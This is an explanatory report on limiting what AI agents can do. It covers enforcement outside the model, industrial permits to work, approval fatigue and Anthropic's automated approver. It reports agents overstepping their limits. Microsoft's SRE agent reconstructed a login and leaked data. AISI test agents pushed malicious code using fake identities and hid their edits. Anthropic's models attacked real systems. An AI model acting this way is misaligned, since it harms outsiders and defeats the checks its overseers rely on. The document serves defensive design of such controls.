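These grades apply to types of defence, and a particular installation can do worse. The early AutoGPT sandbox, whose definition the agent could overwrite, would have failed the second test. In Li and colleagues' experiments on the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, the file-editing tool could refuse to write to a forbidden location, but the agent could then write there through the command line. The check was outside the model, as it should be, but it covered only one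 of the two routes.

Budgets and schedules also need to be kept outside the agent. Li and colleagues compared agents with a textbook list of 116 operating-system mechanisms and found no counterpart for 65 of them, including all six for rationing resources. So by default, nothing inside the agent caps its use of memory or of tokens, the units of text in which companies bill for model use. In the same study's tests of coding agents, a false date in a note changed no decision in 30 runs, because the agents checked the system clock. But when a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. Access periods should therefore be timed by a clock that the agent's tools cannot set.

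Most of the audit is based on documentation. Its experiments covered 25 of the 116 mechanisms and tested whether a boundary existed, not how often an attack would succeed. But the case against relying on prompts doesn't depend much on those numbers, because it would hold even if a model only sometimes failed to follow them.

### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft sells an agent for site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping online services running. The agent investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Microsoft engineers Mehta and Agarwal (2026) explain how the company rebuilt the agent on the assumption that it would eventually do the wrong thing.

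Four early failures persuaded them, none of which involved an attacker:

- During a test, the agent's temporary GitHub login expired. The agent read the harness's source code, reconstructed the login procedure, got a researcher to complete it and saved the new credentials for later.
- Asked to interpret a screenshot without a tool for reading images, the agent uploaded it to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. It was only a test image, but it could have been customer data.
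- The agent found a customer's credential in some code, quoted it in its findings and stored it in memory, with a note never to use it.
- The agent was supposed to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine (a simulated computer on shared hardware). The logging service failed after the third check. The situation resembled a past case in which shutting down had been safe, so the agent went ahead.

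A manager could hardly have listed the first two methods beforehand. Microsoft's fix was to stop relying on such lists. The agent had been able to read the harness because the harness ran on the same machine as the agent's code. Microsoft now runs that code in a separate small virtual machine, where the agent can install and run any software. The policy checks and login procedures are outside the virtual machine, and the agent's code cannot reach an outside address unless a rule permits it.

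Microsoft is less confident in hooks than Li and colleagues are. A hook can inspect a command before it runs, but an agent on the same machine may be able to modify the hook, shut it down or bypass it. So a hook is tamper-proof only if it runs somewhere the agent cannot reach.

Passwords were harder because the agent's tools need to log in. Microsoft gives the tools a substitute token, and a separate program exchanges it for a real credential only as the request leaves the virtual machine. Each token works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation, so an agent that steals it can't use it elsewhere. The design is close to Hardy's capability, because permission to act comes attached to a particular target.

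A whole team may share one SRE agent, which creates another confused deputy problem. A junior employee could use the agent to do things they aren't authorized to do, or teach it something that later affects an administrator's session. Microsoft therefore uses each caller's role to decide, before the model starts reasoning, which tools, memories and credentials are available. The agent may have less authority than the caller, but never more.

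The fourth failure is different because the agent had permission to shut the machine down. Microsoft calls this "right authority, wrong action." Limiting access would have prevented it only by taking away a power the agent sometimes needed. For now, the agent can read freely, a person must approve every change, and the system blocks deletions.

The product also has a kind of change order. If a step requires a permission the agent lacks, an administrator can lend it their own permissions until the operation is over, according to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*. The agent has no permissions until the customer assigns it resources, and customers can remove only whole groups of resources, not individual permissions. The agent can run any action available in Azure's command line, so its permissions can matter a great deal.

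Microsoft's engineers describe a network boundary that is closed by default, but the company's network documentation lists unrestricted access as the default mode. The documentation recommends that mode only for short-lived test systems without sensitive data. Microsoft also reports that its engineers recently found an action that they had blocked through one tool but that the agent could still perform through another. Li and colleagues found the same flaw in the coding agents. Microsoft has published no failure rates, so its account is better evidence of what went wrong than of how well the new design works.

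### A scope for the migration job

Using these principles, the clinic could write a scope like this one. Something outside the model enforces every item except the first.

| Item | Limit | What holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliverable | A complete copy on the new server, with the booking software connected to it | Staff compare the two systems |
| Site boundary | Read the old database, write to the new one, change one connection setting | A separate account for each |
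| Network | The old server, the new server and the booking software only | A firewall that the agent cannot configure |
| Budget | £200 of model use, no purchases | A cap in the model company's billing system, and no payment card |
| Schedule | Friday 18:00 to Sunday 20:00 | Accounts that expire by the servers' own clocks |
| Exclusions | No changes to the old database, no messages to patients | A read-only account and no access to email |
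| Changes | One extra right for one step, if the manager on call agrees | An administrator's account that the agent never holds |

Retiring the old server is no longer part of the agent's job. A member of staff will do it after the machine has stood untouched for a week. Keeping the server also makes the time limit safer, because if the agent's accounts expire on Sunday evening when it is only halfway through, the clinic can open on Monday with the old system.

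The limits protect the deliverable least, because the agent has to write to the new database and no permission can stop it from writing the wrong dates there. The limits confine that mistake to a copy that nobody is using yet, but someone still has to find it before Monday.

Patients' data could also leave by a route the firewall doesn't cover. The harness sends the results of each tool call to the model, which probably runs on another company's computers. If the agent displays a page of appointments to check their format, the model receives the patients' names too. The clinic could show the agent only the structure of the tables and some invented records, and let an ordinary program copy the real ones. Microsoft is trying out a filter that removes sensitive text from tool results before the model receives them, but it can only remove what it recognises.

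Many agents can start sub-agents to do part of the work, and the sub-agents' permissions also need to be settled in advance. In the three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, a sub-agent inherits its parent's permissions. A sub-agent started only to count records could therefore also write to the new database. To prevent this, the clinic would need to give the counting job its own read-only account.

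If the new server runs out of disk space on Saturday night, the agent has to ask for the right to enlarge the disk, and the work waits if the manager is asleep. Handing over the administrator's password on Friday would avoid the delay, but it would also remove most of the limits in the table. It would be better to agree beforehand that the agent stops if nobody answers.

### Do useful tasks have natural limits?

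All this would be easier if the work people want from AI had limits of its own. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that it mostly does. He expected a growing collection of services, each performing a task such as translating a text or designing a component, rather than the single very capable agent with an open-ended goal that many writers on AI risk had imagined. Such services, he wrote, typically aim at "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

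A customer who orders a translation wants it to be accurate, quick and cheap. Developers who optimise a system for this will usually reduce the time and computing power it uses. A system that tried to acquire more computers, or to prevent anyone from switching it off, would be worse at translation. Such behaviour makes sense for a system whose goals have no limits in scope or time, but Drexler argued that even a very intelligent system need not have such goals. If this is right, a scope of work mostly records limits the task already has, and enforcing them should make the system little less useful.

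Drexler didn't conclude that the danger disappears. The organisations that use these services may still compete for power, and some people will want AI systems that plan and act in the world.

Richard Ngo agreed with Drexler that services might replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do everything. But Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

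Ngo's main reason was that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing the reply, Ngo had to keep revising an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and could not see how separate services would share that work. Requiring people to understand every part and connection would also make a system less competitive, since systems trained as a whole were already beating hand-assembled designs. The services would also need an overseer to choose and combine them. For a complex plan, it would need broad knowledge of the world and would have to work over long periods, much like the agent Drexler hoped to avoid. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, in which case they would disagree about how well such a system could compete.

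Today's agents give some support to both. Companies use the same general model for many jobs, which fits Ngo's expectation that unifying services that need similar abilities would be more efficient. But a company can still limit each job the model does by setting a narrow task, a budget and a deadline. At the clinic, separate programs for copying, counting and switching the connection would be easier to check than one agent. They would also be less useful if the old database had undocumented quirks, and such quirks may be why the clinic wanted an agent.

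However, limiting an agent's task does not guarantee that its methods will be limited. The agent can still go to extraordinary lengths to reach a modest goal if the means are available.

### When access is wider than authority

In July 2026, AI agents went beyond a bounded task in tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Their task was to solve a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

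That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people messages and files in an attempt to get them or their coding tools to run the contents. One agent left public offers of collaboration for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm, but it concedes that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

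No agent broke out of the sandbox. AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools. The model companies' filters against misuse were off so that the tests could measure the most the models could do. Nobody had told the agents not to use the connection against outsiders, because AISI had not thought such an instruction clearly necessary for models trained to behave well.

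AISI is cautious about the cause. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. But in other runs, agents behaved the same way with all the information they needed. It is also unclear when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or whether they thought it was all part of the test. An agent at a clinic would have an easier task and its usual filters, so these runs are weak evidence of how often it would do anything similar.

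In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls this an authority failure, meaning that the agent could do more than anyone had meant to authorise. In a containment failure, an agent defeats the controls around it. OpenAI reported a failure of this kind in August 2026 after an incident in its own evaluations. A stronger sandbox helps against a containment failure, but it would have made no difference to AISI's agents, which used a connection the institute had given them.

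AISI has decided that containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its limits. It is building detailed network controls into these tests, as it already had in its other evaluations, rather than simply adding the missing instruction to the prompt. Staff will have to justify internet access each time.

A list of approved websites might not be narrow enough. GitHub, where the agent submitted its malicious code, is also a common place to download tools. Microsoft had the same problem with its SRE agent, which needs to reach many of the sites where it could leak a stolen credential. The agent's tokens therefore restrict the operation as well as the address. The equivalent for AISI's tests would be a connection that lets an agent download tools but not open an account, post a comment or submit code.

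## Permits to work: authorise, isolate, hand back

Some jobs need a dangerous power for a short time. A refinery has to open pipes that normally hold flammable liquid, and the clinic eventually has to delete its old database. Industry handles such steps with a permit to work, a signed document that lists the hazards and precautions for a single job. In Britain, the main guidance comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. HSE's *Permits to work* describes the permit as a document that authorises certain people to do specific work within a specified time.

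Most work needs only ordinary instructions. According to *Permits To Work in Isolation*, a leaflet from Northern Ireland's regulator, HSENI, a site needs a permit when maintenance requires dropping the normal safeguards or introduces a new hazard, such as a welding flame. It also needs one when a contractor's work overlaps with normal production.

### From request to cancellation

Permit systems vary, but most go through similar stages. Suppose a crew has to repair a pump that moves flammable liquid:

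1. The crew requests a permit, identifying the pump by its tag and describing the repair and its limits.
2. Someone who knows the plant lists the hazards, including any that the repair itself will introduce, and decides on precautions. This person also looks for other jobs that could conflict with the repair.
3. Operators isolate the pump by closing valves, draining it and cutting its power. They then test that the isolation works.
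4. A named, competent person who will not do the repair confirms the precautions, signs the permit and enters an expiry time.
5. The head of the crew signs to accept the permit, confirming that the workers understand the job and its dangers.
6. The site displays copies at the pump and in a recognised central place.
7. If the permit expires before the crew has finished, the crew leaves the pump in a safe state and the permit is on hold. Nobody may resume work until someone has checked the plant again, briefed the next crew and signed a new expiry time.
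8. When the repair is complete, the crew hands the pump back, and the person in charge of production signs for it.
9. After testing the pump, the site cancels the permit and keeps the record.

*Lead Process Safety Metrics* (2021), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, limits permits for high-risk work to 12 hours or the current shift. It also distinguishes three grades of isolation for pipework. In a positive isolation, workers physically disconnect the equipment, for instance by removing a section of pipe. A proved isolation relies on closed valves, with a vent between or beside them that shows whether they hold. A non-proved isolation also relies on closed valves, but workers cannot check whether they hold before opening the system.

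Isolations need testing because a closed valve may leak and a switch may not control the circuit on its label. NHS Lothian's *Planning and Performing Suitable Isolations Procedure* (2023), written for hospitals around Edinburgh, requires staff to prove every isolation before they open anything. The University of Greenwich tells its staff never to assume that electrical equipment is dead because a switch is off. They must also try the test instrument on a known live source before and after using it, since a broken tester gives the same reading as a dead circuit.

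HSE warns that issuing a permit "does not, by itself, make a job safe". The form helps only if people carry out the checks on it and the right people learn the results. HSE's *Permit to Work Systems* lists ways the process can fail, including wrong information on the form, an unrecognised hazard and a crew handing back plant in an unsafe condition. In one case, an employee knowingly bypassed the permit system to help an operator. Nobody assessed the operator's breathing line, and the operator inhaled nitrogen instead of air.

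### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people, two of them rescuers. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. Much of the evidence was on the seabed and key witnesses had died, so the inquiry could establish only the most likely cause.

The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid consisting mainly of propane. That day, pump A was out of service for a repair under one permit. A crew working under a second permit had removed the pump's pressure relief valve for testing and put a metal plate over the open pipe. The crew could not finish the valve job before the shift ended. According to the summary of the inquiry in CCPS's *Building Process Safety Culture* (2005), the supervisor suspended the valve permit and returned it without telling the operators how far the job had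 got.

Neither permit referred to the other. Macleod and Richardson explain in *Piper Alpha* that the platform kept suspended permits in the safety office, where staff filed them by trade, not location. Even an operator who looked up pump A there could have missed the valve permit. The valve was a floor above the pump and about 15 metres away. At the shift handover, the crews discussed the pump repair but not the missing valve, which nobody had recorded in the logs.

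At about 21:45, pump B stopped and would not restart. The night crew knew that pump A had a repair permit but that the repair had not begun, so it was reasonable to try starting pump A. Nobody had locked its isolation valves, and operators could reopen them from a panel beside the pump after reconnecting the air supply. Nobody had tested the plate for leaks either. The inquiry concluded that as little as 30 kilograms of condensate had probably escaped before it ignited.

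Other layers of protection then failed. The crew had left the fire pumps on manual to keep divers from being sucked into the inlets, and smoke and flames prevented anyone from reaching the controls. Tests two months earlier had found that about half the sprinkler heads in one of the worst-hit areas were blocked.

Cullen found that the permit procedure was inadequate, people did not follow it, they lacked adequate training and nobody monitored it. Signatures and gas test results were often missing. The rules required maintenance staff and operators to inspect the site together before signing off a permit, but operators were busy with their own handover at that time, so maintenance staff got used to leaving the forms on a desk.

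Managers did not check the system independently. They received no reports of problems and, in the words CCPS quotes, "knew that things were going all right". Yet ten months before the disaster, a contract worker had died on the platform in an accident that exposed weaknesses in the permits and handovers. A senior technician had also raised concerns about the permits at company headquarters. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a procedure is working, because people who have stopped following it have little reason to say so.

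Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended that every permit system include locking and tagging the isolation valves (Vielvoye, 1990, *Oil & Gas Journal*). If pump A's valves had been locked, the night crew would have needed a key to open them, even though they had never seen the second permit.

### What the steps become in software

For an agent, one credential can serve as both permit and lock. The clinic can issue a credential that works for one operation on one database for half an hour, and the command fails without it. Microsoft's single-use tokens work much like this. The rest of the procedure also has counterparts, though some are weaker than the originals.

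| Step | Counterpart for an agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent asks for one operation on one named target | It reaches the same result by an operation that needs no permit |
| Hazards and precautions | A person who knows the system lists them | Nobody thinks of the hazard |
| Isolation and test | The owner closes routes to other systems, then tries to use them | Someone checks the settings but not the connection |
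| Authorisation | A named person approves, and the harness records who, what and when | The record shows only a shared account |
| Acceptance | A member of staff takes charge, and the harness checks the command against the permit | The member of staff does not understand the command |
| Display | One list shows every open permit for a machine | Somebody starts a job outside the harness |
| Expiry or suspension | The credential stops working at a set time | The job halts halfway through |
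| Hand-back | Someone tests the result independently of the agent | The test covers only part of the result |
| Cancellation | The owner revokes the credential and confirms that it no longer works | A copy or an old session still has access |

Acceptance is the part of a permit that carries over least well to AI agents. A worker who signs a permit can refuse the job and will be exposed to its hazards. An agent can easily write "I understand the hazards", but that is poor evidence of what it will do an hour later. The clinic therefore needs a person to accept the permit on the agent's behalf.

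Software has an advantage over paper permits when jobs overlap. Suppose the clinic's agent is about to delete the old database while another agent, under a different permit, has paused the backups to install an update. Each job may be safe by itself. If both permits are in one system, the harness can block the deletion permit while the backup permit is open, but only if someone has recorded that the backup job affects the old database. On Piper Alpha, the two permits for the same pump weren't linked, so an operator had to know there was another form to look for.

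Long jobs also have something like a shift change. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness may shorten the history or start a new session from a summary. If the summary omits a suspended job, the agent may act as the night crew did. The harness should keep a list of open permits separate from the summary and check it before every relevant command.

The permission layers in today's agents differ widely. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents. At one extreme, Mini-SWE-Agent limits only the cost and the number of steps. At the other, Codex combines written rules, a model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox. An edition from three months earlier covered eight of the same agents, and between the two editions developers moved some rules about behaviour from prompts into configuration,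 where they are easier to compare with a permit.

### Isolation that nobody had tested

Before releasing a model, Anthropic runs cybersecurity exercises much like AISI's, with an invented company as the target. In some, Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test computers were online.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described the results. The company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. As in AISI's tests, the usual safeguards against misuse were off. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the exercises, had known about the connection. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies.

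The prompt was like a permit marked "isolated" by someone who had not tested the valves. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the mistake. No one outside had raised the alarm, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test environment.

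In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. The new scan also found the four known incidents again, which gives some reason to trust it, much as an electrician trusts a tester that has just responded to a live wire.

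In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe the story that the systems were simulated. In its September assessment, after further analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their task recklessly.

The most worrying case involved Mythos 5, which published harmful software on a public site, where 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown individual results from the run, without the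 history, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

Opus 4.7, an older model, made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because they shared a name and the model could reach it. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An accurate description of the job can therefore affect an agent's behaviour, but the clinic should not depend on it, as Mythos 5 shows.

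Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the test computers had been cut off as intended. That seems right, and testing the connection takes little effort. But an ordinary test beforehand would probably have shown OpenAI's environment to be closed, because the models got out through a flaw that nobody had known about.

The pipework grades suggest physically disconnecting the computer as a stronger option. The clinic cannot do this fully if its agent's model runs on another company's machines, but it could unplug a backup disk while the agent works. The agent could not then reach the disk even through a flaw in a firewall.

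### Who writes the rules

Filling in a permit takes time, and an agent may take hundreds of actions in one job, so researchers have looked for easier ways to set permissions. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 systems that let individual users decide what an agent may do. They also tried out five commercial agents.

Each system has to turn a user's wishes into something that can stop an action. First, the user can describe a rule in ordinary language, choose from options such as "always", "once" and "never", or write code. The system then derives an internal rule. An AI model may translate the user's words or guess the rule from the task, or ordinary software may convert the user's choices in a fixed way. Finally, while the agent works, the rule can be enforced by another AI model, by ordinary code, or by the user answering a question each time.

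Michael and Roesner identify three recurring aims. Twelve of the 21 systems try to keep the user's effort low. Eleven have formal rules, written in a precise notation with a defined meaning. Twelve enforce their rules deterministically, in ordinary code or by asking the user, without an AI model's judgement. Of the twelve low-effort systems, five also have deterministic enforcement and two have formal rules, but none meets all three aims.

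The aims conflict. Suppose the clinic's manager types "delete nothing until the copy is safe". This takes a few seconds, but ordinary software cannot interpret "safe". A model can translate the sentence into code, but the translation may be wrong or influenced by text an attacker has planted. The manager could instead specify that both databases must have the same number of records and the same appointments for the next three months, and that a backup must restore correctly. Ordinary code could enforce that rule, but writing it would take the manager much more work.

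Michael and Roesner nevertheless think a system could achieve all three aims, because existing systems already combine them in pairs. They consider AC4A and PRUDENTIA the closest. AC4A lets users write rules in ordinary language or pick from a list, but its formal basis is not fully worked out, and it leaves enforcement to toolmakers, who may use AI for it. PRUDENTIA has formal rules and deterministic enforcement, but it prompts the user too often to count as low-effort.

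None of the 21 has a proof that its enforcement code works correctly, although this code is usually a small part of the agent, which makes it a good candidate for proof. All but one assume that the agent and the company providing it are benign. Most designers had planted instructions and honest mistakes in mind, so the review offers little evidence about an agent that deliberately looks for gaps in the rules.

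Michael and Roesner tested the commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most repeatedly asked the user for approval or left the decision to a model. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that required permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance. In its agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, they found no way to set permissions at all. The Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting, but it sometimes approved actions without asking the user, and in one test it created an email draft this way. Codex also had an automatic reviewer, but users had to turn it on. The companies do not publish how these systems work internally and may have changed them since the tests.

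AI agents often lack a way to cancel a permission as a site would cancel a work permit. Only six of the 21 research systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. The commercial agents generally did better, but once a user had given Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, access to a folder, the app offered no way to withdraw it. A new session started without that access, but anyone who reopened the old session regained it.

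### A permit to delete the old database

Industry can make its permit forms demanding because it uses them for few jobs. The IChemE Safety Centre warns against writing permits unnecessarily, since this devalues them. The clinic can likewise rely on the general limits for most of the agent's work and write an exact permit for the one step it cannot easily undo.

The weekend's scope left that step to a member of staff. If the clinic decides to have the agent do it after all, the permit could look like this, with the deletion eight days after the move.

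| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title and related permits | Delete the old appointment database. The migration permit is closed, and no other permit is open for either server or the backup |
| Target | The database on the old server, identified by the server's serial number as well as the database's name |
| Work and limits | One deletion command, written out in full. No changes to the new database, the backup or anything else on the old server |
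| Hazards | The copy is incomplete, some program still uses the old database, or the agent deletes the new database, which has the same name |
| Precautions | Staff have compared the two databases, restored the backup on a spare machine and found no use of the old database for a week |
| Isolation | The agent can reach the old server but not the new one. The backup disk is unplugged |
| Test | From the agent's environment, a technician connects to the old server, fails to connect to the new one, then connects to the old one again |
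| Authorisation | The clinic's manager signs, with name and time |
| Acceptance | The technician signs, and stays until the job is over |
| Validity | Monday, 19:00 to 19:30, using an account that can delete only this database |
| Suspension | At any error, the technician disables the account. Restarting requires new tests and a new signature |
| Hand-back | The technician checks that the booking software works and the backup still opens, and the manager takes the system back |
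| Cancellation | The technician deletes the account, confirms that its password no longer works and files the record |

The test follows the electricians' rule. If the technician tried only the new server, a failed connection could mean either that the isolation worked or that the test was faulty. Connecting to the old server before and after trying the new one rules out most faults in the test.

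Once the clinic fixes the command in advance, a simple script could run it just as well, so the clinic hardly needs an agent. The same is probably true of any permit exact enough for software to enforce fully. An agent's ability to find a method becomes less useful to the clinic as the permit specifies the method more precisely.

A permit also depends on someone recognising that a step is hazardous. HSENI describes permits as a record that people have considered "all foreseeable hazards". A welder knows when a job involves welding, and a site can require a permit for all welding. An agent that is short of disk space on Saturday night might delete temporary-looking files that the booking software needs on Monday. If its account can already delete files on the new server, nothing will prompt it to request a permit. Fail-safe defaults help only with actions that need an access right the agent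 lacks.

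## Who approves: tired people and automated checkers

A permit protects a site only if the person who signs it would notice a bad request and refuse it. On Piper Alpha, signing off a permit had become a formality. The firm in the earlier example assumed that its approver would miss one damaging action in ten. Anthropic found that people missed a dangerous command from a coding agent more than eight times in ten. If the firm's approver missed that many, and the other two layers were unchanged and still assumed independent, the firm should expect a harmful event about every 12 years instead of every 100.

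### What people let through

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of whether people refuse dangerous permission requests. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it followed 50 or more other requests.

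This decline is approval fatigue, the loss of attention as a person answers many similar requests. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. They had little to lose, since they were working in an environment built for the study. Developers may look harder when their own files are at stake. Anthropic was also testing a product that it wanted to make the default. The decline within a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had just as little at stake at the start.

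In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone is weak evidence that people approve without reading. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. They seem to read the plans, though they may reject one simply because they prefer a different approach.

People did better in an experiment with fewer and clearer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond its assigned tasks. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these. They read plain descriptions instead of computer commands, and supervising was their only task. Their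 decisions also depended on the action, with 88 per cent letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight but only 21 per cent letting it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Two surveys from autumn 2026 asked software developers about their habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, while a third skimmed them and a fifth approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, though most said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

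Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61 per cent. Careful code review does not make up for a careless approval, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

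Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to approve things without close review. Of this group, 70 per cent often did so, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users might both hear of more problems and approve more. Respondents who worked on safety-critical systems were less careful than other developers with six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentages may be unreliable, but nothing in the results suggests that concern makes developers more careful.

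*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines the causes of 290 publicly reported cases of agents misusing their access to files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically, and in 31 the request gave too little information to judge (some cases involved both). One user asked an agent to replace a single word in a file and was then asked to approve a shell script. People write such reports after something has gone wrong or when they have found a flaw, so the numbers do not measure how often approval fails, but they suggest that many failures happen before anyone has read what the agent is about to do.

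### Why asking more can be less safe

If a reviewer's attention can run out, every request uses some of it, even when the proposed action is harmless. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works out the consequences for a guard that gives each proposed action a risk score, allows those with low scores and escalates the rest to a person. If the guard escalates too few actions, it lets dangerous ones through itself, but if it escalates too many, the person tires and approves dangerous actions along with the rest. The fewest dangerous actions get through at an escalation rate somewhere in between.

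Turan assumes that a reviewer catches everything up to a capacity of *C* requests and then gets steadily worse. The chance of catching a dangerous action after *ℓ* requests is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's catch rate for dangerous actions falls to half by the 50th request and is one in five from the 65th onwards. Turan ran this model on 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to include many hard cases.

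| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that the best rate falls below 100 per cent because of the assumed fatigue curve, and the experiment involved no human reviewers. Results from Anthropic's testers support the curve's downward slope but not its assumption that reviewers start out perfect. If people miss five in six from the start, asking them less often saves less attention.

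An attacker could exploit the same weakness. In Turan's simulation, the attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones. If the guard escalates 88 per cent of routine actions, 50 harmless actions are enough to get the malicious one approved 40 per cent of the time. If it escalates 26 per cent, the attacker never succeeds with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

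Asking less often helps only if the guard can tell which requests matter, and opinions on this differ. Turan had one language model play three reviewers, who each labelled the 125 actions as safe, needing approval or forbidden. The most relaxed reviewer called 87 actions safe and the most cautious called 45 safe. Their overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because one model played all three reviewers, this figure is at best a rough guide to how much people would disagree. It still illustrates why someone has to choose how much risk to accept before anyone can say whether a guard is making mistakes.

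*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) also simulated users who tire, and similarly concluded that cutting approval requests helps only if the important ones remain. The best policy depended on how quickly the simulated users tired.

In Yan's experiment, people who received fewer requests did not approve a smaller share of the overreach. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. People approved 46 per cent of the overreach, compared with 40 per cent in the group that saw all 18 requests. A third group set standing rules for four categories of action before the day began. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, but the results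 suggest that people approve many actions because the actions look helpful, and that reducing the number of requests won't change this.

### Anthropic's automated approver

Software does not tire, so companies have started to let models approve routine actions. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company describes its checker in unusual detail. An action passes through these steps:

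1. Fixed rules allow tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files. They also allow specific actions that the user has approved in advance, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead without a check, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can review the changes.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block the action. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Its first stage gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking.
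4. If the first stage would block the action, a second stage looks at the same information again and reasons step by step before deciding.
5. If the second stage also blocks it, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, however, the classifier did worse on tests of overeager actions, which are meant to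 serve the user's goal but go beyond what the user authorised.

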